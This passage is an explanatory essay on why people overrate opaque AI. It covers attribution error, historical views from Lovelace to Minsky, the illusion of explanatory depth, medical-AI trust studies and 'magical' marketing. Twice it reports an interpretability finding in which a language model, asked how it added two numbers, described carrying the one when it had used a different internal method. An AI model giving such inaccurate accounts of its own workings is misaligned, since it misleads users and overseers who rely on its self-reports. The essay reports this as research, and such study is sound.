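# Why people overrate AI they cannot understand: opacity, magical expectations and hype

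## The claim that people overrate machines they cannot understand

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things that seem to take intelligence when a person does them, such as playing chess, translating a letter or answering a question. Since the middle of the twentieth century, the field has several times attracted great hopes and a lot of funding, and more than once it has lost both. One old explanation is that when a machine becomes too complicated for ordinary observers to understand, they believe it can do more than it can. Customers and investors act on that belief, and the machine then falls short of it.

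Laid out step by step, the explanation is a chain with five links:

1. Observers cannot tell how a system produces its results. This condition is called *opacity*.
2. So they do not know the system's limits.
3. So they expect too much of it.
4. So they pay too much for it, or for shares in the company that makes it.
5. So disappointment follows, and the money leaves.

The person at the start of the chain is usually a *lay observer*, someone who judges an AI system without technical knowledge of how it works. Each step in the chain needs its own evidence. Not knowing a machine's limits does not by itself lead people to overrate it. Someone who doesn't know whether a program can read handwriting may assume that it can or that it can't, and something else (hope, advertising, a likeness to human speech) has to lead them to assume that it can. The people who misjudge the machine may also not be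 the ones who pay for it. Uncertainty also compounds across the steps. If each of the four steps followed from the one before it 80 percent of the time, the whole sequence from opacity to disappointment would occur only about 41 percent of the time (0.8 to the fourth power).

A companion claim is that people who find out how a system works think less of it and stop calling it intelligent. The saying in the field is "if it works, it isn't AI". Together, the two claims can explain almost any opinion of a machine, high or low, which is a good reason to define what would count as rating it wrongly.

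### What counts as overrating

*Attribution error* is the success rate an observer expects of a system on a task, minus the rate the system achieves:

attribution error = expected success rate − measured success rate

Suppose a shopkeeper expects a program to answer 90 of 100 tax questions correctly, and it gets 70 right. The error, expected minus actual, is +20 percentage points, and a positive error is *over-attribution*. If the shopkeeper also expects the program to produce usable translations of 40 of 100 letters, and it produces 75, the error is −35 points, which is *under-attribution*. One person can make both mistakes about the same program, and averaging the two errors (−7.5 points) would hide them both.

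Measuring how much people overrate a system means subtracting its measured success rate from the rate they expect. Someone who says the public overrates AI without naming a task or a result has so far reported only a disagreement with the public. The measurement also has to come from the system people have in mind. If they expect 60 successes in 100 attempts and the version on sale achieves 45, they overrate it by 15 percentage points. If next year's version achieves 85 and their expectation hasn't changed, they underrate that version by 25 points.

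Overrating can be measured by subtracting a system's measured success rate from the rate people expect, but both rates can be hard to establish. Some expectations can't be expressed as a number. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has compared technology that people do not understand to magic, whose limits nobody can state. Measured rates can be unreliable guides too. Developers commonly test AI on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by experts from many institutions, describes an "evaluation gap" in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. A manager who reads that a program scored 90 percent on a benchmark and expects 90 percent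 at the office may therefore overrate it without any magical thinking.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an account of the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, with long notes of her own. In the last, Note G, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that people who meet a new subject tend "first, to overrate what we find to be already interesting or remarkable", and then to undervalue it when they discover that they have gone too far.

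Lovelace's remedy was to describe what the engine did. It could not originate anything, but it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. It could carry out the four operations of arithmetic on any numbers, combine quantities by the rules of algebra, substitute one formula for another, and change course when a specified condition arose. She thought that only building and trying the engine could settle, to everyone's satisfaction, whether it could follow all of mathematical analysis. Such a trial would in effect have supplied the measured half of attribution error, but nobody could carry it out in 1843.

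Lovelace's remark supports only part of the claim, because she attributed the overrating to what is new and striking and did not mention failure to understand the mechanism. She also had high hopes for the engine even though she understood it. In Note F she showed that three of its punched cards could do the work of 330 in solving a set of ten equations, then wrote that the machine's latent value might be "almost incalculable".

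On 31 October 1946 Admiral Mountbatten told the British Institution of Radio Engineers that it was now possible to evolve "an electronic brain", and newspapers around the world took up the phrase. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) collects the reactions. One Swiss newspaper looked forward to instant solutions to international conflicts, and another foresaw the end of the world. On 7 November the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree wrote to *The Times* that the phrase credited the machine with capabilities it did not have. In 1949 he added that the phrase would suggest to the layman that such equipment could think for itself.

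Hartree's complaint is nearly the same as today's claim that people overrate machines they cannot understand, though it rests on his assumption about what laymen would conclude. The public picked up the word "brain" from Mountbatten, a former naval wireless officer who had patented inventions. The team working on Alan Turing's planned computer had briefed him, so the layman's ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

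In 1948 Alan Turing, a British mathematician who had helped to found the theory of computing, wrote a report called "Intelligent Machinery" for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he wrote that how far people regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing's properties. They are little tempted to imagine intelligence if they can explain and predict its behaviour, or if they see little plan in it. One man may therefore consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

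Suppose a chess machine scores every possible move from a short table, with so many points for a capture and so many for a check, and plays the move with the highest score. One man sees only the board. When a bishop retreats and a rook is captured four moves later, he sees a plan. Another man has the table and uses it to predict each move. Both have watched the same games, and they may agree to the percentage point on how often the machine wins. If so, neither makes an attribution error about its chess, and they disagree only about whether to call the machine intelligent. Turing's case therefore bears on the companion claim, that people are less willing to call a system intelligent once they understand it. It does not directly support the claim that ignorance leads people to expect too much. For that, the first man would also have to expect, because he saw a plan, that the machine can do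 other things that a planner could do and a table of points cannot.

Turing followed the passage with an experiment. Two rather poor chess players, A and C, sit in separate rooms with a way to pass moves. A third man, B, works a "paper machine" by following written rules with pencil and paper, exactly as a computer would. C plays against either A or the paper machine and has to work out which. Turing wrote that C might find it quite difficult to tell, and that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment himself, though he gave no figures. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, identifies this as the first version of the imitation game, or Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation. The set-up contains both of Turing's observers. C sees only the moves, while B carries out every rule by hand and so is unlikely to mistake the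 result for cunning. Turing reported that playing such a machine gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive. Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA gave people a similar feeling in the 1960s.

Scholars of Turing disagree about whether an observer who imagines intelligence in a machine is making a mistake. *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"* (Proudfoot, 2014) interprets an "emotional" concept as what philosophers now call a response-dependent one. Whether such a concept, like "red" or "beautiful", applies to a thing depends in part on how the thing appears to normal observers in normal conditions. On this reading, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, who cannot be an expert on machines, in an imitation game open to any topic. Proudfoot denies that this makes intelligence depend only on the observer, because Turing also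 gave weight to the properties of the object. The philosopher Peter Millican takes Turing to have meant something closer to a warning that people's assumptions colour their judgements of intelligence and that they should guard against this.

If Proudfoot is right, the lay observer held responsible for the error in the chain is the judge Turing chose, and there is no fact about intelligence wholly separate from observers that this judge could overestimate. The dispute does not affect success rates, since whether a machine wins 30 games in 100 does not depend on what "intelligence" means.

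In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing applied the same thought to brains. He said that once people can see cause and effect at work in the brain, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research in the United States, wrote in a 1961 survey of the field that "intelligence" seemed to him little more than a name for "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared it with depth in mathematics. Once someone really understands a proof, its content seems trivial, although they may still marvel at how anyone discovered it. Programs seem trivial in a similar way, because the high-level routines only call other routines, and the low-level ones that do the work are loops and sequences of trivial operations. Minsky did not conclude that machines cannot think. He argued that human beings might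 also seem less mysterious once somebody understood how they were put together.

Minsky's phrase contains two conditions, respect and incomprehension. Turing's passage contains a similar pair, since nobody is tempted to imagine intelligence in behaviour with no apparent plan. On both accounts, people don't credit a machine with intelligence merely because it baffles them. They must also see it do something impressive, and the five-link chain leaves out that condition.

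### Language models

In a footnote to the same survey, Minsky answered the objection that computers do only what their programmers tell them. He wrote that a programmer may set up a system that evolves, and that its limitations may be unclear even to the programmer. That is a fair description of the language models behind today's chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude. In another footnote, however, he predicted that brain-like networks of simple elements would never threaten to compete with deliberately designed programs in problem-solving power. Language models belong to that broad family of networks, so in this case an expert underestimated what machines could do.

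A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs again, building up a reply. The computation consists largely of multiplications and additions, using billions of multipliers called *weights*. Developers start with random weights rather than choosing each one, and run the model on enormous quantities of text. At each point, a training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers turns the predictor into an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some recent gains also come from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they give a final answer.

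A programmer who opens an ordinary tax program can find the line that applies a higher rate to income above 50,000 and tell from it what the program will do at 49,999. Someone who opens a file of a language model's weights might find 0.0173 next to −0.2041, and neither number represents tax or anything else that has a name. A single weight affects many different replies, and each reply depends on a vast number of weights. A developer can inspect every weight but lacks a translation of them into rules.

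*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, illustrates how much work it takes to understand even part of a model's computation. It says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us". Anthropic's researchers traced how one model adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel computations, one for the approximate sum and one for its exact last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, so users can't count on learning a model's method by asking it. At the time, the researchers needed a few hours to understand what their technique showed for a prompt of only tens of words, and it captured only a fraction of the computation.

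Turing's second observer had found out the machine's rules, but nobody has found out more than a few of the rules of a language model. How and why such models acquire new capabilities is often hard to predict "even for developers", according to another line of the safety report that Computer Weekly quoted. Developers still know far more than a lay observer about what a model can do, but much of that knowledge comes from running it on thousands of tasks and counting the successes. A lay observer can look up those counts without learning anything about the model's weights.

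## Opacity: what observers cannot see, and why most opaque machines do not seem magical

Opacity depends on the observer. A program that calculates income tax is opaque to most taxpayers but not to the programmer who wrote it. Opacity also depends on the question. The programmer may know why the program calculated a tax bill of £4,000 without knowing how the computer's chip multiplies two numbers.

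An opaque machine can still be predictable. Most people could not explain how a pocket calculator multiplies 17 by 23, but they would expect it to get the right answer. Conversely, a physics student can write down the equations for a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum, but nobody can predict its swing for long because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. People who don't know how a machine works may still know its limits, as with the calculator, because they can learn what it will and won't do by using it or by hearing from others who have.

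### Secrecy, training and scale

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning, which builds programs by adjusting them on examples. The first is secrecy. A company may hide how its system works to keep an advantage over rivals, or to stop people from gaming it, as spammers would if they knew what a spam filter looked for. The second is a lack of technical training, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third is scale. A program may combine thousands of features of its input in ways that don't correspond to steps of human reasoning, so even a trained reader with full access cannot follow it.

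All three can affect a single decision. Suppose a company's screening software rejects a job applicant. The vendor doesn't publish the software, the applicant couldn't read the code if it did, and if the software is a large neural network, the vendor's own engineers may be unable to trace the rejection to a reason. A programming course would teach the applicant to read the code, but the vendor still wouldn't have to publish it, and the applicant would be no better than the engineers at interpreting the network's weights.

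Education can remove only the opacity that comes from lack of training. A court order, an outside audit or the vendor can end secrecy. Several developers of language models publish their weights, but those models are no easier to understand than the secret ones. The expert systems of the 1980s, by contrast, ran on written rules that a trained reader could follow. If the opacity that comes from scale were enough to make people overrate AI, builders would be as prone to the error as their customers, so an explanation that blames lay observers has to rely mainly on their lack of training.

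### How far builders can read their own models

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what goes on inside a trained model. The Anthropic researchers who traced how a model adds 36 and 59 built a more readable approximation of the model, whose parts often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they mapped which parts were active and how these influenced one another, then checked the map by interfering with the model. When the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a part for Texas was active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced Texas with California, the model answered "Sacramento". However, they reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

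Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build models that would be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each part had few connections to the others. They could then isolate the few parts that make a model close a quotation in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These models are much less capable than commercial ones, and they cost far more to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to narrower work whose usefulness it could measure. By then, builders could explain some individual answers and test the explanations by experiment, but nobody could explain how a whole commercial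 model worked.

### Weber's streetcar passenger

Opacity alone isn't enough to make people expect too much of a machine. Most passengers don't understand how a streetcar works, yet they don't have wild expectations of it. In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber said that a passenger who isn't a physicist has no idea how the streetcar gets moving, and doesn't need to know. The passenger can count on the streetcar's behaviour and acts accordingly.

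Weber thought that modern people understood their tools much less well than hunter-gatherers understood theirs. He argued that the modern world still seems free of magic because people know or believe that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". A streetcar passenger, for example, assumes that the streetcar has a mechanism and that somebody could explain it.

Scientists rely on the same assumption at work. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, the psychologist Frank Keil (2010) points out that most researchers who use brain scanners to study thinking have only a modest grasp of how the scanner's signals become a result. They trust colleagues who know the physics and the computing, but they are selective about whom they trust, and ignore astrologers' theories of the brain. Keil argues that laypeople get by in a similar way, because they have a very crude idea of how things work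 but a better idea of who would know.

As with the streetcar, few people could say how a lift stops level with the floor, how a microwave oven heats soup without heating the air around it, or how a cash machine retrieves an account balance. Yet people don't expect a lift to move sideways, a microwave oven to chill a drink or a cash machine to give sound investment advice. For the jobs people use these machines for, the attribution error is probably close to zero.

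Language models are a harder case for Weber, because a user who wanted to know how one produced a particular answer might find that nobody knows. But this isn't enough to explain why AI seems magical and the streetcar doesn't, since people also take for granted things that experts can't fully explain. Weber's own example was money. He bet that almost every economist in the hall would give a different explanation of why it buys sometimes more and sometimes less, yet his listeners presumably went on spending it without awe. Similarly, surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though scientists still cannot fully explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness.

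### What else it takes

Opacity alone can't explain why some machines seem magical and others don't. A machine may seem magical when its task seems to need a human mind, as writing a letter of condolence does, unlike pulling a carriage along rails. But people change their view of which tasks need a mind. In 1946 newspapers called a machine that did arithmetic a brain. Hardly anyone would say that of a pocket calculator now, although most owners have no idea how it works.

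Novelty may matter as well. Electric streetcars had been running in Germany since 1881, so Weber's audience in 1917 had had plenty of time to get used to them. But novelty and opacity together are not enough, because a new model of dishwasher has both and excites almost nobody.

A third possibility is that people know of no record of failures. Streetcar passengers know that the car stops when the current fails, runs late in heavy snow and cannot leave its rails. They have learned its limits without learning how it works, so the second link of the chain doesn't apply to them. Such a record takes time to build, which may be partly why novelty matters. It is especially hard to build for a chatbot. Users can ask it for almost anything, so each of them sees only a small sample of its failures. Its developer may also replace the underlying model within months, so what someone learned last year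 about its arithmetic may no longer be true.

Comparing streetcars with chatbots can't show which of these conditions matters most, because the two differ in all of them. Researchers could separate the conditions with an experiment. They might show all participants the same impressive performance by a chatbot, tell half of them about its past failures, and ask everyone how often it would succeed at a list of other tasks.

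### Thinking that one understands

Passengers may also see no magic in a streetcar because they think they know how it works. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term *illusion of explanatory depth* for people's tendency to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

The participants first learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that they then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of the mechanism, tried to answer a question that required understanding it, and read an expert's explanation. They also gave new ratings of their understanding, the first straight after writing each explanation, as Wilson describes in *Strength and Persistence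 of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*.

People started out fairly confident. In *You Do Not Think Alone*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman told Cook that their first ratings averaged about the middle of the scale. They rated themselves lower after trying to write an explanation. Keil reports that people may come up with only one or two correct parts of something as simple as a cylinder lock or a flush toilet.

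Rozenblit and Keil also asked about facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. Ratings for these fell little or not at all, so general overconfidence does not explain the result. Wilson mentions another possible explanation, regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average when people give them a second time. That would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it does not easily explain why an average that began near the middle of the scale fell, or why ratings fell for zips and hardly at all for film plots. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

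Trying to explain some things seems to lower people's confidence that they understand others too, though the effect may not last. Wilson had people explain six devices and then rate their understanding of those six and six others. Their ratings fell even further for the devices they had not explained. In a second experiment, the illusion of understanding had at least partly returned a week later.

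Rozenblit and Keil suspected that people mistake seeing the parts of a thing for knowing how the parts work together. People may also mix up two kinds of knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" The person wants to know which button to press and isn't interested in radio waves. Someone who knows which button to press may feel that they understand the speaker.

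A third explanation comes close to Weber's. Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb, whose experiments Wilson summarises, told people about invented phenomena. People rated their understanding of a phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it and that the explanation was easily accessible, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Weber's passenger believes that an explanation is available, but these participants also seem to have counted it partly as their own.

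Felt opacity, a person's sense of not knowing how something works, can therefore differ widely from real opacity. Many people who use a flush toilet don't know how it works, but they don't notice this until somebody asks them to explain it. People who don't know how a machine works may be unsure of its limits, but it can hardly seem magical to them unless they notice that they don't understand it.

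AI may not feel opaque to everyone. A language model has no visible parts that a user might mistake for an explanation, and journalists often call such models black boxes. But a chatbot is easy to operate, and it will explain itself in fluent prose if asked. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that, as search engines and AI make answers easier to get, people will increasingly overestimate how deeply they understand things.

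### When a black box puts people off

In medicine, people are less willing to use AI when they feel they cannot understand it. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants, followed by a field study. They argued that people avoid medical AI partly because it seems like a black box, and partly because they wrongly think they understand how doctors make decisions.

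A poster by Cadario (2020) gives figures from an earlier version of the project. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer, then tried to explain the process and rated themselves again. The average fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for doctors, but only from 3.99 to 3.83 for algorithms. Participants began more confident about the doctor, although they could not see the doctor's reasoning either. After they tried to explain, the gap between the two averages shrank by a little over a third, from 1.09 points to 0.69.

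Two further experiments tested whether a brief explanation would change people's willingness to use each service. Only some participants saw a picture of how the diagnosis works. In one version of the picture, the algorithm compares a photograph of a mole with a library of moles known to be benign or cancerous, then classifies the mole as low or high risk.

| Willingness to use (1 to 7) | Doctor | Algorithm | Gap |
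|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment, no explanation | 5.18 | 4.61 | 0.57 |
| Same experiment, with explanation | 5.32 | 5.31 | 0.01 |
| Other experiment, no explanation | 5.73 | 4.66 | 1.08 |
| Same experiment, with explanation | 6.07 | 5.49 | 0.58 |

The gap between doctor and algorithm vanished in one experiment and shrank by almost half in the other, and willingness to see the doctor did not fall in either. The researchers also placed two Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. Both described an algorithm that checks whether moles are cancerous, but only one explained that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on the plain advertisement 3.29 percent of the time and on the one with the explanation 6.36 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because clicking on an advertisement does not show that someone would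 trust a diagnosis, and Google's system influences who sees which advertisement.

These results count against the idea that opacity generally draws people in, but they don't show that people underrate medical AI. Cadario and colleagues measured willingness to use a service, while attribution error requires an expected success rate. A patient might expect the algorithm to be right more often than the doctor and still prefer the doctor. Indeed, the researchers concluded that reluctance did not come only from worries about performance. (People also turn away from algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, which is a separate effect.)

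The picture also reduced felt opacity much more than real opacity. People who saw it rated their understanding of the algorithm at 5.71 in one experiment and 5.92 in the other, compared with 4.20 and 4.50 among those who didn't. But the picture did not explain how the program decides that two moles are similar, which is the difficult part.

An explanation can raise trust without helping anyone judge when trust is deserved. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment on skin conditions in which participants relied more on an AI's suggestion when it came with a written explanation, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the explanation often made them more confident in it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes patients who arrive at an appointment convinced of a chatbot's mistaken diagnosis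 because the chatbot explained it so well.

*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports on interviews with 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or had studied people who did. Several said that AI decisions were much more opaque than human ones, which made mistakes harder to find. One, who worked in law, gave the example of the scores that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, which a defence lawyer cannot cross-examine as they could an expert witness. Some participants thought better of chatbots because they could ask them follow-up questions. Being able to ask questions makes a system feel less opaque, but the answers are poor evidence of how it works. For example, one model's explanation of how it had added two numbers described carrying the one, when it had actually used a different method.

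In these cases the alternative to the AI was a human whose reasoning people believed they could follow or question, and a mistake could harm someone's health or take away their freedom. But someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday poem can see right away whether it is any good, and nobody will ask how the chatbot wrote it. That person has little reason to mind the opacity, which may add to the charm. In later studies by Longoni, Stephanie Tully and Gil Appel, people who knew less about AI were more open to using it, partly because it seemed magical to them. The two sets of findings are compatible if opacity attracts people mainly when they are admiring a result and repels them when they have to rely on it or answer for it. The same person could then be delighted by a chatbot's poem but refuse to let a program read a scan.

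## Magical expectations: when a machine's limits are unknown

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published what he called his third law in a 1968 letter to the journal *Science*: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic." Brooks (2017), in an essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI, used the law to argue that someone who cannot tell how a thing works cannot tell what it is unable to do. Such a person may form a *magical expectation*, which has no limit attached because the person does not know what sets the limit.

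### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks imagines bringing Isaac Newton from the late seventeenth century to the present-day chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, which Newton knew, and handing him an iPhone. On it Newton watches a film of the English countryside, hears some church music and learns to enlarge the pages of his own annotated copy of the *Principia* with two fingers. He had split white light into colours and explained gravity, but Brooks thinks he could not work out even roughly how the device works. Newton then sees it light up the dark, take photographs, record sound, do arithmetic to many decimal places and count his steps.

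He might also expect it to work forever, as a prism does, because he would not know that it needed recharging. And since it can give light without fire, he might think it could turn lead into gold.

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The observer cannot explain the device.
2. Without an explanation, he cannot infer its limits.
3. So nothing bounds what he expects of it.
4. So he expects more than it can do.

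The first step holds for Newton, who died long before anybody understood electricity, but it is weaker for someone who buys a chatbot subscription today, because that person can have a partial explanation of how it works. A customer who knows only that the chatbot runs on a company's computers can infer that it will stop working when the internet connection fails.

The second step fails for any device that the observer can try out, because people learn limits by use, as streetcar passengers do. Newton's phone would run out of power within a day or so, and he would need only a piece of lead to test whether it could make gold. Clarke's second law, which Brooks also quotes, is that the only way to discover the limits of the possible is to go a little way past them into the impossible.

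But Brooks mainly has in mind machines that do not exist yet, which nobody can try out. He criticizes people who argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hoped-for or feared kind of AI that could act in the world much as a person does. The argument is therefore stronger against a forecast about the machines of 2050 than against a customer's opinion of a product on sale.

The third step confuses not knowing where a limit lies with believing that there is no limit. Newton could decline to guess. If he did guess, he would draw on things he already knew. The idea that the phone lasts forever comes from his experience of prisms, and the idea of gold comes from alchemy, which he studied for years. A visitor from the same century with no interest in alchemy might never think of gold. Ignorance makes such expectations possible, but the observer's other beliefs both suggest and limit what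 he expects.

The fourth step fails on one of Brooks's own examples, because people who don't know a machine's limits can underrate it as well as overrate it. Brooks asks whether Newton would guess that he could use the phone to talk instantly to people anywhere in the world, and he might well not. Suppose Newton gives the phone a 20 percent chance of making gold and no chance of reaching someone in another country. His attribution error is then +20 percentage points for the gold and nearly −100 for the calls.

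### Claims that nobody can refute

Brooks also argues that once a technology has crossed the line into magic, claims about it are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could show them to be wrong. When he doubts the dangers of AGI, people tell him that he does not understand how powerful it will be, and he replies that this is not an argument.

Some magical claims about technology are much harder to refute than others. "This phone can turn lead into gold" is a magical claim, but Newton could quickly refute it. A single failure would refute "this phone can do anything." But no failure of an existing machine can refute "one day a machine will be able to do anything," because the claim gives no date. It would be just as hard to refute if the person making it understood the technology perfectly. Testing it would require a specific task, a success rate and a year.

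Sceptics can protect their claims in the same way. "No machine will ever really understand a story" can't be refuted unless the sceptic says what a machine would have to do to count as understanding one. Brooks wavers about AGI. He writes that it is of course possible in principle, but later that "we have no idea whether it can even exist". He also says its properties are completely unknown. If so, we have as much reason to doubt a confident forecast that it will be feeble as one that it will be overwhelming.

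He ends by reminding readers that everything in the universe has limits. This is true, but it doesn't help us work out where the limits of AI lie. The speed of light limits every spacecraft, but knowing that would not have helped anyone in 1960 work out whether one could carry people to the Moon.

### Admiring what one could not do oneself

Even if ignorance alone does not raise expectations, admiration might. In *The Technology of Enchantment and the Enchantment of Technology* (1992), the British anthropologist Alfred Gell argued that a well-made object enchants people when they cannot grasp how anyone managed to make it.

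One of Gell's examples comes from the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, whose people sail to other islands to exchange shell valuables. The carved and painted prow-boards on their canoes are supposed to dazzle their exchange partners on the shore into handing over better shells than they had intended. Gell thinks the pattern disturbs the eye only mildly, but that the partners take such fine carving as evidence that the canoe's owner has powerful magic. He shows that people credit the board if the partners hand over more, but not that the partners actually do.

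His other main example is a memory of visiting Salisbury Cathedral when he was about eleven. The building made no great impression on him, but in a side-chapel he saw a matchstick model of it, about two feet high. He had often worked with matches and glue himself, so he understood the modeller's problems, but he could not imagine having the skill and patience to solve them. Filled with awe, he put his penny into the collecting box in front of the model.

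Unlike Newton in the chapel, the young Gell knew a good deal about how people make such models, and he would probably have been less impressed if he had never handled a matchstick. He did not expect the model to do anything. If he overrated anything, it was the modeller, and Gell remarks that building such a model may not be "as difficult, or as easy, as one imagines". In the five-link chain from opacity to disappointment, people pay too much because they expect too much, but Gell gave his penny out of awe, with no false belief about how the model would perform.

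Gell can also explain why some opaque things, such as streetcars, fail to impress people. Most people could not explain the chemistry of a photograph, but he writes that nobody would give tuppence for a colour photograph of a letter rack. Yet a painting of a letter rack by the American artist John F. Peto, so exact that it looks like a photograph, is famous. People compare the painter's abilities with their own and conclude that they could never do that, whereas a photographer seems only to press a button.

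The implications for AI are unclear. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem also only presses a button, so by this reasoning they should get no more credit for the poem than for a snapshot. People might still admire the program or the company behind it if they think they could not write poems themselves.

### Enchanted by success

In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) put more weight on the machine's success. They use the title phrase for a way of talking about deep learning, which is machine learning that uses networks with many layers. People who talk this way present the systems as magical and beyond present science, yet accurate enough to reveal who somebody is or what they feel. Campolo and Crawford accept that marketing plays a part, but they think such talk flourishes most when the systems work.

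Campolo and Crawford use the example of AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A reporter for *Wired* called one of its moves in the second game beautiful, and Lee said it had left him speechless. Campolo and Crawford point out that the program had trained on a huge collection of earlier games and was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond any human player.

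Experts, like lay observers, sometimes describe AI in terms of magic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in an interview that deep learning was to a large extent "still a kind of magic", and François Chollet, then at Google, compared makeshift changes to learning algorithms to folklore and magic spells. An expert can call a system magical without making an attribution error. Russell was admitting that nobody could fully explain why deep learning worked so well, and someone can admit that while knowing exactly how often it works.

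Campolo and Crawford see the harm in people accepting a success rate in place of an explanation. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a neural network could tell gay from heterosexual men in photographs from a dating website 81 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for human judges. For women the figures were 71 and 54 percent. Campolo and Crawford don't dispute the percentages, but they object that Wang and Kosinski found it hard to say why the network did better and speculated about a disputed biological theory for which the percentages were no direct evidence. If the designers of such a system can plead that nobody understands it, no one has to take responsibility for what it does to people.

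Someone overrates the network if they assume that its 81 percent accuracy would hold for passport photographs, or for the faces of people who aren't white, whom the researchers had left out. Accepting the figure itself is not over-attribution. A system's success can hide a limit even from the people who built it. Campolo and Crawford describe an experiment in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that no human viewer would notice, and an image-recognition program then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

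### Sparks and mauve gradients

Some sellers encourage people to think of AI as magic. Making Science Public (2026), a blog on how people talk about science, describes how corporate imagery and executives' language combined references to alchemy and algorithms, and concludes that the impression of magic was at least partly intentional.

In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) examined the buttons and menus for AI features. Over four months they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new features in 53 programs and apps, including products from Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. The most common symbol for an AI feature was a spark, and the designers favoured mauve gradients, which people associate with magic. Unlike a picture of scissors, a spark doesn't help users guess what a button does.

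Beignon and colleagues argue that companies use this imagery to present AI as an all-purpose tool "without ever saying what it does not do". Users then find it hard to complain about a result, because nobody promised them a particular one. For example, the French search engine Qwant offered a "flash" answer, written by a language model, that appeared long after the ordinary search results. A user who thinks of the answer as magic doesn't know how long it should take.

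This evidence shows what designers do, but not whether users believe them. The researchers collected examples that they, their acquaintances and their social media followers had noticed, and did not ask users what they expected. They even suggest that talk of magic can prepare people for failure, since someone who thinks of a prompt as a spell may expect to need several attempts. The imagery is also older than the present enthusiasm for AI. Steve Jobs said in 2007 that the iPhone's touch screen worked like magic, and Photoshop had a magic wand in 1989, though probably few people expected it to do more than select part of a picture.

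### Who finds AI magical

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel asked people whether AI seemed magical to them. Across seven studies, they compared people's *AI literacy*, or objective knowledge of AI, with their willingness to use it.

The three researchers came upon the question by accident. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025), Longoni explains that they needed a measure of AI literacy for another project and found that existing ones tended to confuse what people know with what they think they know. They wrote their own test and tried it out by checking whether people who scored well were keener to use AI, but the people who scored badly were keener. The researchers assumed they had made a mistake and reran the study several times, with the same result. All 36 senior executives they asked at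 a European insurance company shared their intuition, saying they would target new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

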